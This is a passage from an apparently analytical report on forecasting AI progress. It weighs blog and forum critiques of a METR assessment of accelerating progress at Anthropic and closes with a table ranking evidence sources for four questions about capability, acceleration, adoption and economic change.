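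The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, argued in November 2026 that the acceleration may simply be Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it started training models to reason on a large scale, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If the cause was the same, each company had a single speed-up, and Anthropic's is weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

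The catch-up explanation fits the public data well, and forecasters can test it. A single catch-up should leave Anthropic's progress fast but steady, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make progress accelerate as models improve. METR's interviews and internal data could already count against it, but outsiders can't tell how strongly.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fitted the data quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9, and part of the year's progress would be a jump that may not happen again.

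In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he first wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments was a likely one. He also argues that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it provides no evidence about whether AI will need scarce data from other fields before it can outperform experts everywhere.

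Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction, though he was more impressed. He took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of the pace without a compute shortage rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, but shortages could still slow progress later.

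The objections justify giving METR's assessment less weight, but not ignoring it. A forecaster might treat it as one good source with a wide margin of error, and give it the most weight on whether Anthropic has sped up, less on why, and very little on what happens outside AI research.

### Weights for four questions

The best ranking of the sources depends on the question. Given their track records, forecasting panels deserve little weight on what a new model can do and a good deal of weight on the economy.

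Better evidence may become available on whether progress is speeding up. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra, who came third in a contest to forecast AI's progress in 2025, wants companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Unlike the share of code written by AI, that figure would show how far people have withdrawn from both writing and reviewing code. Cotra also wants companies to run randomised trials when they introduce AI products internally. Companies could send confidential figures to a third party that would publish only an industry total, but Cotra doubts this would keep the figures anonymous with so few companies.

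In the table, M marks entries based on measurements, such as a known delay, error rate or track record, and J marks judgements based on the cases and arguments in earlier sections. Every entry on when to change the weights is marked J, because nobody has yet tested a set of weights against later events.

| Question | Weight most | Use as a check | What should change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
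| Has a task become feasible? | Users who tried earlier models on the same task and can check the result (J) | Independent tests, typically published a month after release (M) | If the ability is dangerous or the public has no access, rely mainly on company and government testers (J) |
| Is progress speeding up? | An index of many benchmarks, with unreleased models where possible; its false alarm rate was 38% in simulations (M) | Staff reports of uplift, and trials that compare new models with old ones (J) | Trust the index more if several companies speed up at once, and less as its tests become too easy (J) |
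| Will firms adopt AI? | Payments by firms that tend to adopt early (J) | Large, regular surveys of ordinary firms (M) | Trust payments less after a change in prices or products, or if the surveys don't follow within a year or two (J) |
| Will the economy change? | Forecasting panels, which have been right so far about GDP and jobs (M) | Official statistics on output and employment (M) | Give capability measures more weight if finished products start to increase as fast as the work done with AI (J) |
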